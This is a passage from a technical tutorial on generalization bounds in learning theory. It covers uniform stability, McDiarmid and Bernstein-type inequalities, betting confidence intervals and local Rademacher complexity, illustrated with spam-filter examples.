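risk(S) and emp(S) are the risk and empirical risk of that predictor. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to emp(S), because the predictor was not fixed in advance. But f is a function of n independent examples, so McDiarmid's inequality applies once we know how much replacing one example can change f.

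### The stability condition and the bound

Write ℓ_S(z) for the loss, between 0 and 1, that the predictor trained on S has on example z. The algorithm has uniform stability γ if

|ℓ_S(z) − ℓ_T(z)| ≤ γ

for every example z and every two samples S and T of size n that differ in one example. An algorithm that ignores its data has γ = 0. The memorizing predictor has γ = 1, because taking an email out of its sample can turn a right answer on that email into a wrong one. Uniform stability is a worst-case condition, like the bounded-differences condition, and does not depend on the distribution of the examples.

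Let T be the sample S with example i replaced. Training on T instead of S changes the loss on any fixed example by at most γ, so the risk also changes by at most γ. In the empirical risk, the losses on the n − 1 unchanged examples each change by at most γ. The remaining loss is now on a different example and can change by as much as 1, which changes the average by at most 1/n. So f changes by at most 2γ + 1/n.

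To bound the mean of f, let Z′ be a new example, and let T be S with Z′ in place of Z_i. The expected risk is the expected value of ℓ_S(Z′). Z_i and Z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves expected values as they were, and it turns ℓ_S(Z′) into ℓ_T(Z_i). Hence

E[risk(S) − ℓ_S(Z_i)] = E[ℓ_T(Z_i) − ℓ_S(Z_i)] ≤ γ

Averaging over i gives E f ≤ γ. The squared difference constants sum to (2γn + 1)²/n, so McDiarmid's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

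f ≤ γ + (2γn + 1) sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With γ = 0 this is the one-sided margin for a predictor fixed in advance.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved the bound in a slightly different form. They measure stability by removing an example, and if β is the largest change in loss that a removal can cause, then

f ≤ 2β + (4βn + 1) sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so γ is at most 2β. Setting γ = 2β makes the two bounds identical.

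For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122. An algorithm with γ = 1/n gets a bound of 0.037, three times the margin for a fixed predictor. With γ = 1/√n = 0.01 the bound is 2.5, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. More data doesn't help when γ shrinks like 1/√n, because the bound approaches sqrt(2 ln 20), about 2.45, as n grows.

### Which algorithms are stable

Suppose a predictor forecasts a number y between 0 and 1 by w·x, where x is a list of features of length at most 1 and w is a list of weights. Regularized least squares chooses the w that minimizes

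F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² + λ‖w‖²

The regularization strength λ > 0 sets how heavily long weight vectors are penalized. We assume the search covers only weights whose forecasts stay between 0 and 1. The squared loss then also lies between 0 and 1, and it changes by at most twice the change in the forecast.

Let w and w′ be the solutions for two samples S and T that differ in example i. F_S curves upwards at least as fast as λ‖w‖², so moving from its minimizer w to w′ raises it by at least λ‖w − w′‖². In the same way, moving from w′ to w raises F_T by at least λ‖w − w′‖². When we add the two inequalities, everything cancels except the losses on the old and the new example i. Each of these differs between w and w′ by at most 2‖w − w′‖, so

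2λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (4/n) ‖w − w′‖

The two weight vectors are therefore at most 2/(λn) apart, no forecast changes by more than that, and

γ ≤ 4/(λn)

Bousquet and Elisseeff get the same result for kernel methods, where the largest value of k(x, x) replaces the limit on the length of x. Without the restriction on the forecasts, comparing the solution with w = 0 shows only that ‖w‖ ≤ 1/√λ. Forecasts can then be as large as 1/√λ, and the same argument gives a stability of order 1/(λ²n) when λ is small.

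A larger penalty makes the algorithm more stable but pulls forecasts towards zero. If every label is 1 and every example has the same feature vector of length 1, the forecast is 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 that is 0.5, and the bound on the gap for 10,000 examples is 0.11. At λ = 0.1 the forecast improves to 0.91, but the bound rises to 0.995. Feldman and Vondrák describe the general trade-off for learning problems with convex losses. The penalty can raise the risk by an amount of order λ, and instability adds an amount of order 1/(λn), so the sum is smallest when λ is of order 1/√n. With that λ, γ is also about 1/√n, the size at which McDiarmid's bound fails. They find the same for gradient descent on smooth convex losses, where a larger total step size fits the data better but makes the algorithm less stable.

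The zero-one loss needs a different treatment because it can change only by 0 or 1, so an algorithm without internal randomness has either γ = 0 or γ = 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use the numerical score behind each yes-or-no answer. Their substitute loss is 1 when the score has the wrong sign, 0 when it has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and falls linearly in between. It is never below the zero-one loss, so a bound on its risk also bounds the error rate. Suppose the spam filter is a support vector machine, which scores emails with a weight vector and uses the same penalty λ‖w‖². With 10,000 training emails, feature vectors of length at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the error rate exceeds the average substitute loss on the training emails by at most 0.037 at λ = 1, 0.26 at λ = 0.1 and 2.5 at λ = 0.01.

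Large neural networks that can fit random labels are a problem for stability bounds, as they are for bounds over a class. If training reaches zero loss on coin-flip labels, the mean gap on such data is at least 1/2. The bound E f ≤ γ holds for every distribution, so γ is at least 1/2, which is too large for any bound based on γ to be useful for the same network on real labels. Bousquet and Elisseeff warn that their method does not suit algorithms that simply minimize the empirical risk. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, suggest estimating the risk of such algorithms by the leave-one-out error, which tests each example on a predictor trained without it. They add that proving useful stability for realistic cases would take more work.

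### Why McDiarmid's inequality is wasteful here

The difference constant 2γ + 1/n allows for the case where replacing one training example raises the risk by γ and lowers the empirical risk by γ. If every example could change the gap this way regardless of the others, the gap would fluctuate by about γ√n. But a change in the predictor usually changes its losses on training examples and on new examples by similar amounts, so most of the change cancels in the gap.

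We can make this precise by writing the gap as nearly an average of n terms. For each i, let T again be S with a new example Z_i′ in place of Z_i, and define

g_i = E′[risk(T) − ℓ_T(Z_i)]

where E′ averages over Z_i′. Training on T never involves Z_i, so Z_i is a fresh test example for the resulting predictor, and g_i has mean zero given the other n − 1 examples. Going from S to T changes the risk and the loss by at most γ each, so f differs from the average of the g_i by at most 2γ.

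Each g_i can still vary considerably as the other examples vary, since each of them can change it by up to 2γ. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the 2002 argument would give the same bound if, apart from the part that depends on Z_i alone, all n terms were copies of one random variable. In fact they are almost uncorrelated. For i ≠ j, write g_i* for g_i after we replace example j with a new one, and g_j* for g_j after we replace example i. Then

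E g_i g_j = E[(g_i − g_i*)(g_j − g_j*)]

because each of the three extra products on the right has mean zero. In each of them, one factor averages to zero over an example that the other factor does not involve. Both differences are at most 2γ in size, so |E g_i g_j| ≤ 4γ². Also, E g_i² is at most 1/4, since given the other examples g_i is a constant minus a number between 0 and 1. The mean square of the average is therefore at most 4γ² + 1/(4n), and the root mean square of the gap is at most

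2γ + sqrt(4γ² + 1/(4n))

This bound no longer contains the factor √n. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01 it equals 0.041, and Chebyshev's inequality then shows that the gap is at most 0.18 with probability at least 95%, compared with 2.5 from McDiarmid's inequality. Feldman and Vondrák first proved a bound of this order, E f² ≤ 16γ² + 2/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff's earlier bound on E f², 6γ + 1/(2n), gives a useless limit of 1.1 on the gap in this example.

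Chebyshev's inequality is again weak at smaller failure probabilities, and when δ is one in a million the 0.18 becomes 41. The goal of later papers was to keep the linear dependence on γ while letting the limit grow only with ln(1/δ), as it does in McDiarmid's inequality.

### Getting rid of the square root of n

In the same 2018 paper, Feldman and Vondrák proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

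f ≤ 8 sqrt((2γ + 1/n) ln(8/δ))

For γ = 1/√n this falls like n to the power −1/4, so it eventually becomes useful. The proof uses differential privacy, which guarantees that replacing one record hardly changes the probability of any output of a randomized procedure. Suppose the gap exceeded t with probability more than δ. Among 1/δ independent samples, introduced only for the proof, one would then probably have a gap above t. A private selection rule can find a sample whose gap is close to the largest, and the selection is itself stable. The argument that bounds the mean of f therefore also bounds the expected gap of the selected predictor, which in turn bounds t.

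A year later Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, reached a limit of order

γ ln n · ln(n/δ) + sqrt(ln(1/δ) / n)

so an algorithm with γ = 1/√n has a gap of order 1/√n apart from logarithms. This gave the first nearly optimal guarantees with high probability for stochastic gradient descent that passes over the data several times.

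Bousquet and colleagues simplified the proof and improved the stability term to γ ln n · ln(1/δ). They work with moments. The p-th moment norm of a random number Y, written ‖Y‖_p, is the p-th root of E|Y|^p, and Markov's inequality gives

P(|Y| ≥ e‖Y‖_p) ≤ e^(−p)

A limit on the norm for p = ln(1/δ) thus gives a limit on Y with failure probability δ. To bound the norm of the sum of the g_i, the proof averages each g_i over the other examples in stages, first over one, then two more, then four more, and so on until g_i depends on Z_i alone. McDiarmid's inequality limits how much each stage changes a single g_i, and the near-independence of the terms keeps these changes from adding up in the same direction. Each stage contributes at most a multiple of pnγ. The factor ln n appears because there are about log₂ n stages (14 for n = 10,000).

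They also showed that their inequality for sums could not improve by more than that factor. Let ε_1, …, ε_n be independent random signs and

g_i = (b/2) ε_i Σ_{j≠i} ε_j

where b is the most that another sign can change g_i. If T is now the sum of all the signs, the g_i add up to (b/2)(T² − n). With probability of roughly δ, T reaches sqrt(2n ln(1/δ)), and the sum is then close to bn ln(1/δ). This does not settle the question for learning algorithms, because a single g_i in the example can be as large as b(n − 1)/2, while losses between 0 and 1 keep every g_i between −1 and 1.

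Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave the first lower bound for an actual algorithm, in December 2020. Their examples point in one of 4n² directions, each with a positive and a negative version, and the algorithm has to reproduce the input. When a direction occurs in the sample, the algorithm shifts its answer slightly towards the version it saw. A typical sample contains no direction twice, so this lowers the loss on all the training examples. On new data both versions are equally likely, and the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. Half of the directions also have larger losses than the rest, and a sample with fewer of these than expected widens the gap further. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is that

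f ≥ γ/4 + 1/(32√n)

with probability at least 3/64. So no bound can have a smaller order than γ + 1/√n, even at a moderate failure probability. Liu and Lu left the dependence on δ open.

### The bound without the logarithm

In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the factor ln n. Their theorem concerns real-valued functions g_1, …, g_n of n independent inputs, which may have different distributions. It makes three assumptions about every i:

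- g_i has mean zero given all the inputs except input i;
- the mean of g_i given input i alone is at most M in size;
- replacing any other input changes g_i by at most b.

Then for every p ≥ 2

‖g_1 + … + g_n‖_p ≤ 16pnb + M sqrt(2pn)

In the application to learning, the examples come from one distribution, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm has uniform stability γ, so M = 1 and b = 2γ. After dividing by n and adding the 2γ that separates the gap from the average of the g_i, they get

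|f| ≤ e · [33γ ln(e²/δ) + sqrt((2/n) ln(e²/δ))]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where e is 2.718…. They do not assume convex losses or limit the number of weights.

The proof splits g_i into its mean given input i and an interaction term, which has mean zero both given input i and given all the other inputs. The means are independent of each other, so a moment version of McDiarmid's inequality bounds their sum. For the interaction terms, the proof first assumes that all inputs are random signs ε_i. As in the Chernoff method, it bounds an expected exponential, which leads to the expected value of a product of n factors 1 + ε_i a_i. Each a_i is small, does not depend on ε_i and changes little when another sign flips.

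Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen interpret this expected value as a count. Draw n independent numbers U_i uniformly between −1 and 1, and map each list x of n signs to the list whose i-th sign is plus when U_i ≤ a_i(x) and minus otherwise. The map leaves x unchanged with probability Π(1 + x_i a_i(x))/2. Adding these probabilities over all 2^n lists gives the expected product, so the expected product equals the expected number of lists that the map leaves unchanged. The map leaves two lists that differ in s places both unchanged only if s of the U_i fall into intervals of length of order s/n. This is so unlikely that the expected number stays below a constant that does not depend on n, and the argument does not need to be divided into stages. To pass from signs to general inputs, the proof draws a second copy of each input and chooses between the copies by coin flips, much as in symmetrization.

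These are the successive limits on the gap, without their constants:

| Source | Order of the bound | Order when γ = 1/√n and δ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, from McDiarmid's inequality | (γ√n + 1/√n) · sqrt(ln(1/δ)) | 1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | sqrt((γ + 1/n) ln(1/δ)) | 1/n^(1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ ln n · ln(n/δ) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n) | (ln n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ ln n · ln(1/δ) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n) | ln n/√n |
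| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ ln(1/δ) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n) | 1/√n |

The constants matter at ordinary sample sizes. With γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen is 4.6 for 10,000 examples, worse than McDiarmid's 2.5. It drops below 1 at about 209,000 examples and reaches 0.46 at a million. Chebyshev's inequality with the mean-square bound gives 0.018 at a million, and it stays better until δ falls to about one in 100,000. For an algorithm with γ = 1/n and 10,000 examples, McDiarmid's bound is 0.037, smaller than the new bound of 0.13. The theorem settles how the gap can grow with n and δ, but one of the older bounds is usually tighter for a particular sample.

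### What no bound based on γ can improve

Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, proved that the factor ln(1/δ) next to γ is unavoidable, even for algorithms with losses between 0 and 1. For every sufficiently large n and every γ up to 1, there is a single algorithm with uniform stability γ whose gap reaches a constant multiple of

min(1, γp + sqrt(p/n))

with probability at least e^(−p), for every p from 1 up to a constant times n.

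A simpler algorithm, which shifts its predictions by γ times a sum T of random signs in the sample, would have a gap of γT²/n. The relevant values of T are about √(np), so the shift is about γ√(np). When γ = 1/√n, this is √p, which takes the losses outside their permitted range. Dewasurendra instead gives the algorithm an enormous number of meaningless features with values plus or minus one. With small probability, one feature has more pluses than minuses by a fixed fraction of the sample size. The algorithm follows that feature with a strength of order γp, which is small enough to keep the losses within range. Because the imbalance is a fixed fraction of the sample size, the gap is also of order γp.

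The number of features grows exponentially with n, so nobody would train such a predictor. The example still shows that a sharper guarantee for a practical algorithm needs more information than γ and the range of the loss. Dewasurendra lists the curvature of the loss, the algorithm's randomness, and stability on typical data as candidates.

Zhu and colleagues note that the term of order 1/√n remains however stable the algorithm is, because it appears even for a predictor fixed in advance. It need not limit the excess risk, which is the risk of the learned predictor minus the lowest risk in the class. In their November paper *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen consider losses that have bounded slope and curve upwards at least as fast as a quadratic with coefficient of order λ. For these losses, the predictor that minimizes the empirical risk has an excess risk of order ln(1/δ)/(λn),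 without a factor of ln n.

The same paper also makes the 1/√n term itself smaller for some predictors. If V is the variance of the learned predictor's loss on a new example, the gap is of order

γ ln(1/δ) + sqrt(V ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ)/n

For losses between 0 and 1, V is at most risk × (1 − risk). If γ and the risk are both of order 1/n, the bound is of order 1/n at a fixed δ. McDiarmid's inequality can't give this rate, because its bound doesn't depend on V.

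## Predictors that are rarely wrong: what ignoring variance costs

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the difference constants, so it gives the same margin for a predictor that is wrong half the time as for one that is almost never wrong. Suppose a spam filter, fixed in advance, makes no errors on 1,000 fresh emails. At δ = 0.05 the one-sided margin is 0.039, so the upper bound on the filter's risk is 3.9%. But a filter with a risk of 3.9% would have less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of making no errors on 1,000 emails.

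For the zero-one loss we can calculate the correct limit directly. If the risk is p, the probability of no errors is (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.05 at p = 0.30%. Any filter with a higher risk would have made at least one error with probability above 95%, so the limit is 0.30%, thirteen times lower than McDiarmid's. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) applies the same reasoning to any number of errors. The number of errors has a binomial distribution, and the limit is the largest p at which the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer is at least δ.

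A zero-one loss with risk p has variance p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at a risk of 1/2 and about 0.003 at a risk of 0.3%. Hoeffding's lemma uses the largest possible variance, 1/4, whatever the risk. The exact calculation avoids this, but it works only when every loss is 0 or 1.

### The relative-entropy bound

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out that Hoeffding's 1963 paper already contained a sharper bound than the one that carries his name. It comes from stopping the proof one step earlier. For a loss x between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0, the straight-line bound from the alternative proof of Hoeffding's lemma gives

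exp(−λx) ≤ 1 − x + x exp(−λ)

The expected value of the left side is therefore at most 1 − p + p exp(−λ), where p is the risk. For the zero-one loss the two are equal. Hoeffding's lemma replaces this expression with a simpler and larger one that does not contain p. If we keep p and apply the Chernoff method, we get, for any q below p,

P(emp ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n KL(q‖p))

where KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

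KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much a coin with probability q of heads differs from one with probability p. Kakade's *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds* states the inequality for any variables between 0 and 1, so applying it requires no more information than applying Hoeffding's.

To use the KL bound, we find the p at which n KL(q‖p) equals ln(1/δ), where q is the filter's observed error rate. When the filter makes no errors, q is 0 and KL(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), so the bound is exactly (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to δ gives p = 0.30%, the same as the binomial calculation.

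Hoeffding's inequality follows from this one because KL(q‖p) is never less than 2(p − q)². When p and q are close together, KL is about (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). That equals 2(p − q)² at p = 1/2 but is 25 times as large at p = 1%. Langford also gives a version that we can compute by hand:

risk ≤ emp + sqrt(2 emp ln(1/δ) / n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n

With no errors, the middle term disappears and the limit is 0.60%, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. When the error rate is far from zero, accounting for variance helps little. For 38 errors on 100 examples and δ = 0.1, Langford's exact interval runs from 0.30 to 0.47, and Hoeffding's from 0.26 to 0.50.

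### Bernstein's inequality and its empirical version

The relative-entropy bound uses only the mean p of the loss, so it has to allow for the largest variance possible with that mean, p(1 − p). Some losses vary much less. A loss with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05 has variance 0.0025, but the relative-entropy bound treats it like a coin flip, which has variance 0.25.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance itself. Let D be the risk minus the loss on one example, which has mean 0, variance V and a value of at most 1. The ratio (exp(y) − 1 − y)/y² increases with y, so

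exp(λD) ≤ 1 + λD + D²(exp(λ) − 1 − λ)

Taking expected values and using 1 + u ≤ exp(u) gives E exp(λD) ≤ exp(V(exp(λ) − 1 − λ)). For small λ the exponent is about Vλ²/2, where Hoeffding's lemma has λ²/8, so V has taken the place of 1/4. The Chernoff method then gives

P(risk − emp ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2V + 2t/3))

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the corresponding margin, using a slightly sharper inequality by Bennett. With probability at least 1 − δ,

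risk ≤ emp + sqrt(2V ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

For a filter with a true error rate of 1%, the variance V is 0.0099 and the margin on 1,000 emails is 0.87 percentage points, compared with 3.9 from Hoeffding's inequality. The true 95% margin is about 0.5 points.

The difficulty is that V depends on the unknown distribution. For the zero-one loss we can write V as p(1 − p) and solve for p, which gives a limit of 0.78% after no errors. For other losses we have to estimate V, and the estimate can be wrong too. Maurer and Pontil allow for both errors. If V_n is the variance of the losses in the sample (with n − 1 in the denominator), then with probability at least 1 − δ

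risk ≤ emp + sqrt(2V_n ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

If the predictor makes no errors on 1,000 emails, the sample variance V_n is 0 and the bound on its error rate is 0.86%. The formula uses only quantities we can compute from the sample.

The proof needs a limit on how far V can exceed V_n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives a poor one. Replacing one loss changes V_n by at most 1/n, so the inequality allows V to be about 0.04 when V_n is 0, and the final bound would be 1.9%. Maurer and Pontil use the fact that V_n is self-bounding. Replacing one loss can lower nV_n by at most 1, and the squares of the largest possible drops, added over all n losses, come to at most nV_n · n/(n − 1). So when V_n is small, no replacement can lower it much, and they get

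√V ≤ √V_n + sqrt(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. At V_n = 0 this keeps V below about 0.007 (using δ/2, since the proof splits the failure probability between the two errors).

These are the upper limits on the risk for 1,000 emails and δ = 0.05:

| Bound | What it needs | No errors | 10 errors | 80 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid or Hoeffding | Losses between 0 and 1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 11.9% |
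| Empirical Bernstein | Losses between 0 and 1 | 0.86% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Relative entropy | Losses between 0 and 1 | 0.30% | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| Exact binomial | Losses of exactly 0 or 1 | 0.30% | 1.7% | 9.6% |

Empirical Bernstein is never the best choice in this table, because for the zero-one loss the mean already determines the variance. It is useful for other losses. For the loss that averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.05, it gives a margin of about 0.0022 with 10,000 examples, while the relative-entropy and Hoeffding margins are both about 0.012. With 1,000 examples, it is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality only if V_n is below about 0.12, roughly half its maximum.

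Maurer and Pontil also use the bound to choose between predictors. Suppose one predictor has a loss of 1/2 on every example, while another has a loss of 0 or 1 and a risk of 1/2 + 1/(2√n). For large n, the second has the lower empirical risk about 16% of the time, so minimizing the empirical risk gives an expected excess risk of order 1/√n. Their method, sample variance penalization, adds a multiple of sqrt(V_n/n) to each empirical risk before comparing them. With a multiple of 2, it picks the worse predictor only about 0.1% of the time. They show that in some problems this lowers the order of the excess risk from 1/√n to 1/n.

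### Intervals from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid estimating the variance as a separate step. Suppose someone claims that the risk is m. We start with a capital of 1 and bet against the claim, one example at a time. After losses x_1, …, x_n the capital is

K(m) = Π (1 + λ_i (x_i − m))

where λ_i is the size and direction of bet i. We may choose it using the earlier losses, within limits that keep the capital from going negative. If the risk really is m, each bet is fair, and the capital is a martingale with expected value 1. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by the extension of Markov's inequality that Reeve's proof also used. So we can rule out every m for which the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05.

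To rule out values of m that are too high, we bet on low losses. The largest allowed bet has λ_i = −1/(1 − m) and multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − m) whenever the loss is 0. After 1,000 emails without an error, the capital is (1 − m)^(−1000), which exceeds 20 when m is above 0.30%. This again matches the exact binomial limit. But a single error would have reduced the capital to zero, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest betting at most half or three quarters of the maximum. Betting those fractions on every email gives limits of 0.60% and 0.40%.

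The method works because the bets can grow when the losses so far have varied little, which narrows the interval without anyone supplying V. It is also less conservative than the Chernoff method. Hoeffding's proof amounts to a game that multiplies the bettor's money by exp(λ(x_i − m) − λ²/8) in each round, and the expected value of that factor is usually below 1, so the bettor loses money on average. For large samples, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's two-sided empirical Bernstein interval has a margin close to sqrt(2V ln(2/δ)/n), the same as if V were known. The Maurer–Pontil interval has ln(4/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the betting intervals were narrower still, especially for losses with low variance and a skewed distribution.

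The guarantee also holds at every sample size at once, so a tester may stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. However, the interval has no formula. A computer has to search for the values of m that have not been rejected, and the result depends on the order of the examples, although averaging the capital over many random orders mostly removes that effect.

### Bernstein forms of McDiarmid's inequality

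Functions that are not averages can also vary much less than their difference constants allow. McDiarmid proved a version for them, which Maurer (2017), in *A Bernstein-type inequality for functions of bounded interaction*, restates. Hold every input except number k at fixed values, and let Var_k f be the variance of f when only input k is random. Let S be the sum of Var_k f over all k, which still depends on the fixed values, and let S_max be its largest possible value. If f never exceeds its average over any one input by more than b, then

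P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2S_max + 2bt/3))

McDiarmid's usual inequality has Σc_i²/4 in place of S_max and no term in b. S_max is never larger than Σc_i²/4, because each Var_k f is at most c_k²/4. Ying derives variance-based bounds without martingales in *McDiarmid's inequalities of Bernstein and Bennett forms*.

For example, suppose we draw 1,000 times from 100,000 equally likely values and count the repeats, meaning draws that add no new value. The mean is about 5. The difference constants are all 1, so McDiarmid's inequality gives an upper bound of 43 repeats at δ = 0.05. Whatever the other 999 draws are, a given draw matches one of them with probability below 1%, so each Var_k f is below 0.0099 and S_max is below 9.9. With b = 1, the Bernstein form lowers the bound to 13 repeats, compared with a true 95th percentile of 9.

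This version is weak because S_max is a maximum. If the 1,000 draws come from only 1,000 values, the other draws may cover half of those values. A new draw is then a repeat with probability 1/2, so S_max is about 250 and the bound is no better than the usual one.

Maurer's own theorem replaces S_max by the expected value of S, and in exchange adds a number J to the coefficient 2b/3. J measures how much the effect of one input depends on the others, and it is 0 for sums. Maurer applies the theorem to the generalization gap of regularized least squares. Its deviation above the mean is then at most

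sqrt(2 E S · ln(1/δ)) + C ln(1/δ)/(λ³n)

where λ is the regularization strength and C is an unspecified constant. The first term is never larger than the one from bounded differences and may be much smaller. The second is small for a fixed λ, but if λ shrinks like 1/√n it grows like √n. Maurer thinks a better argument might reduce λ³ to λ², and then the term would stay constant, which is still not enough.

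### The Talagrand–Bousquet inequality

For the largest gap over a class, Michel Talagrand proved the variance-sensitive inequality, and Bousquet (2002), in *A Bennett concentration inequality and its application to suprema of empirical processes*, found sharp constants for it. Let f again be the largest gap over the class, for losses between 0 and 1, and let σ² be the largest variance of the loss of any predictor in it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

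f ≤ E f + sqrt(2(σ² + 2 E f) ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

For a class with one predictor, E f is 0 and the margin is the one from Bennett's inequality. Klein and Rio, in *Concentration around the mean for maxima of empirical processes*, extend the result to examples with different distributions.

Bousquet's proof uses the entropy method instead of revealing the examples in order. This method bounds the growth of E exp(λf) by adding up the effect of each example while the others stay fixed. Let Z be the largest sum of risk minus loss over the class, and let Z_k be the same quantity without example k. The worst-case change no longer matters because the n differences Z − Z_k add up to at most Z, so the examples cannot all have a large effect unless Z itself is large. Also, each difference is at least the contribution of example k to the predictor that was best without it, which has mean 0 and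 variance at most σ². These two facts lead to the two parts of σ² + 2 E f.

Suppose every predictor in a class has a risk of at most 1% and E f is 0.002. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the new margin above the mean is 0.003, compared with McDiarmid's 0.012. If the class contains a predictor with a risk of 1/2, however, σ² is 1/4 and the new margin is slightly larger than McDiarmid's. Most classes do contain such a predictor, and most also have an E f of order 1/√n. So the new inequality has to be applied to a smaller class.

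### Local Rademacher complexity

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, start from the observation that training is likely to return a predictor with small error, so the complexity of the rest of the class should not matter.

The idea is easiest to see for a predictor with no errors on the sample and an unknown risk r. Its gap is r. It belongs to the subclass of predictors with risk at most r, and their zero-one losses all have variance at most r, because p(1 − p) ≤ p. For a class of VC dimension d, the complexity of this subclass is of order sqrt(r d ln(n/d) / n), and the Talagrand–Bousquet margin is of order sqrt(r ln(1/δ) / n), apart from smaller terms. Both contain √r. So, up to a constant,

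r ≤ sqrt(r) · sqrt((d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and dividing by √r and squaring gives

r ≤ (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n

McDiarmid's margin does not shrink with r, so the same argument would stop at 1/√n.

We don't know r in advance, so a proof has to cover all levels of risk together. Bartlett and colleagues do this by rescaling. They choose a level r and multiply the loss of any predictor whose variance bound T exceeds r by r/T. All the rescaled losses then have variance at most r, and one application of the Talagrand–Bousquet inequality covers them. Undoing the rescaling turns a small gap for the rescaled loss into a gap of at most risk/K for the original one, for a chosen K > 1. For zero-one losses the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

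risk(h) ≤ K/(K − 1) · emp(h) + CK (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n

for some constant C. With K = 2 the empirical risk counts double, so the bound is attractive only when the empirical risk is small.

For a general class, the level is the fixed point r* of a function ψ(r) that bounds the complexity of the predictors with variance at most r, meaning ψ(r*) = r*. If ψ(r) is A√r, then r* = A², so a complexity of order 1/√n gives an error of order 1/n. Bartlett and colleagues show that r* can be estimated from the sample to within a constant factor. We can find r* by starting with r = 1 and applying ψ repeatedly, since each step at least halves the distance to r* on a logarithmic scale.

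For d = 10 and n = 10,000, d ln(n/d)/n is 0.007 and its square root is 0.083. The theorem's constants cancel much of the advantage of the smaller value. The first form of the theorem multiplies r* by 704K, which makes the bound vacuous at this sample size. A second form, for a slightly enlarged class, reduces the factor to 6K.

### When the rate 1/n is possible

This argument needs the variance of a loss to be at most a constant times its mean. That always holds for losses between 0 and 1, but it yields the 1/n rate only if some predictor in the class has a risk near zero. If the lowest risk in the class is L, Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess risk of the predictor with the lowest empirical risk by a constant times

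sqrt(L r*) + r*

With L = 0.08 and r* = 0.007, the first term is 0.024 and dominates. It shrinks only like 1/√n, apart from logarithms.

When L is not small, a rate near 1/n for the excess risk requires a condition on differences between losses. Let h* be the best predictor in the class. The condition is that, for some constant B and every h, the variance of ℓ_h − ℓ_h* is at most B times the excess risk of h. A predictor nearly as good as h* must then have nearly the same losses as h*, so most of the randomness cancels when we compare them.

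The squared loss satisfies the condition when the class is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and no forecast is off by more than 1. If y is the true value, the losses of h and h* differ by (h − h*)(h + h* − 2y), which is at most 2|h − h*| in absolute value. The variance of the difference is therefore at most 4 E(h − h*)². In a convex class, the excess risk of h is at least E(h − h*)², so the condition holds with B = 4.

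Under the zero-one loss, two predictors can have nearly equal risk even though the difference between their losses has high variance. Suppose they always disagree, and the first is right with probability 1/2 + ε. The second has excess risk 2ε, but the losses differ by 1 on every example, so the variance of the difference approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Telling the predictors apart takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, so with n examples the excess risk of the chosen predictor can be of order 1/√n. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov showed that this difficulty disappears for classification if few inputs have labels that are close to coin flips.

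A fast rate therefore requires a small bound on the variance as well as a variance-sensitive inequality. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for objectives defined by an optimization over a set of examples. A Bernstein-type bound is available there, but the only variance bound that holds in general is the square of the largest possible change, which does not improve the rate.

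## Unbounded losses and dependent data

Suppose a program forecasts a delivery van's position, and its loss is the squared distance between the forecast and actual positions, in square kilometres. Its errors to the east and to the north are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/2. These errors can be arbitrarily large, so the loss has no upper limit, and McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound at any sample size.

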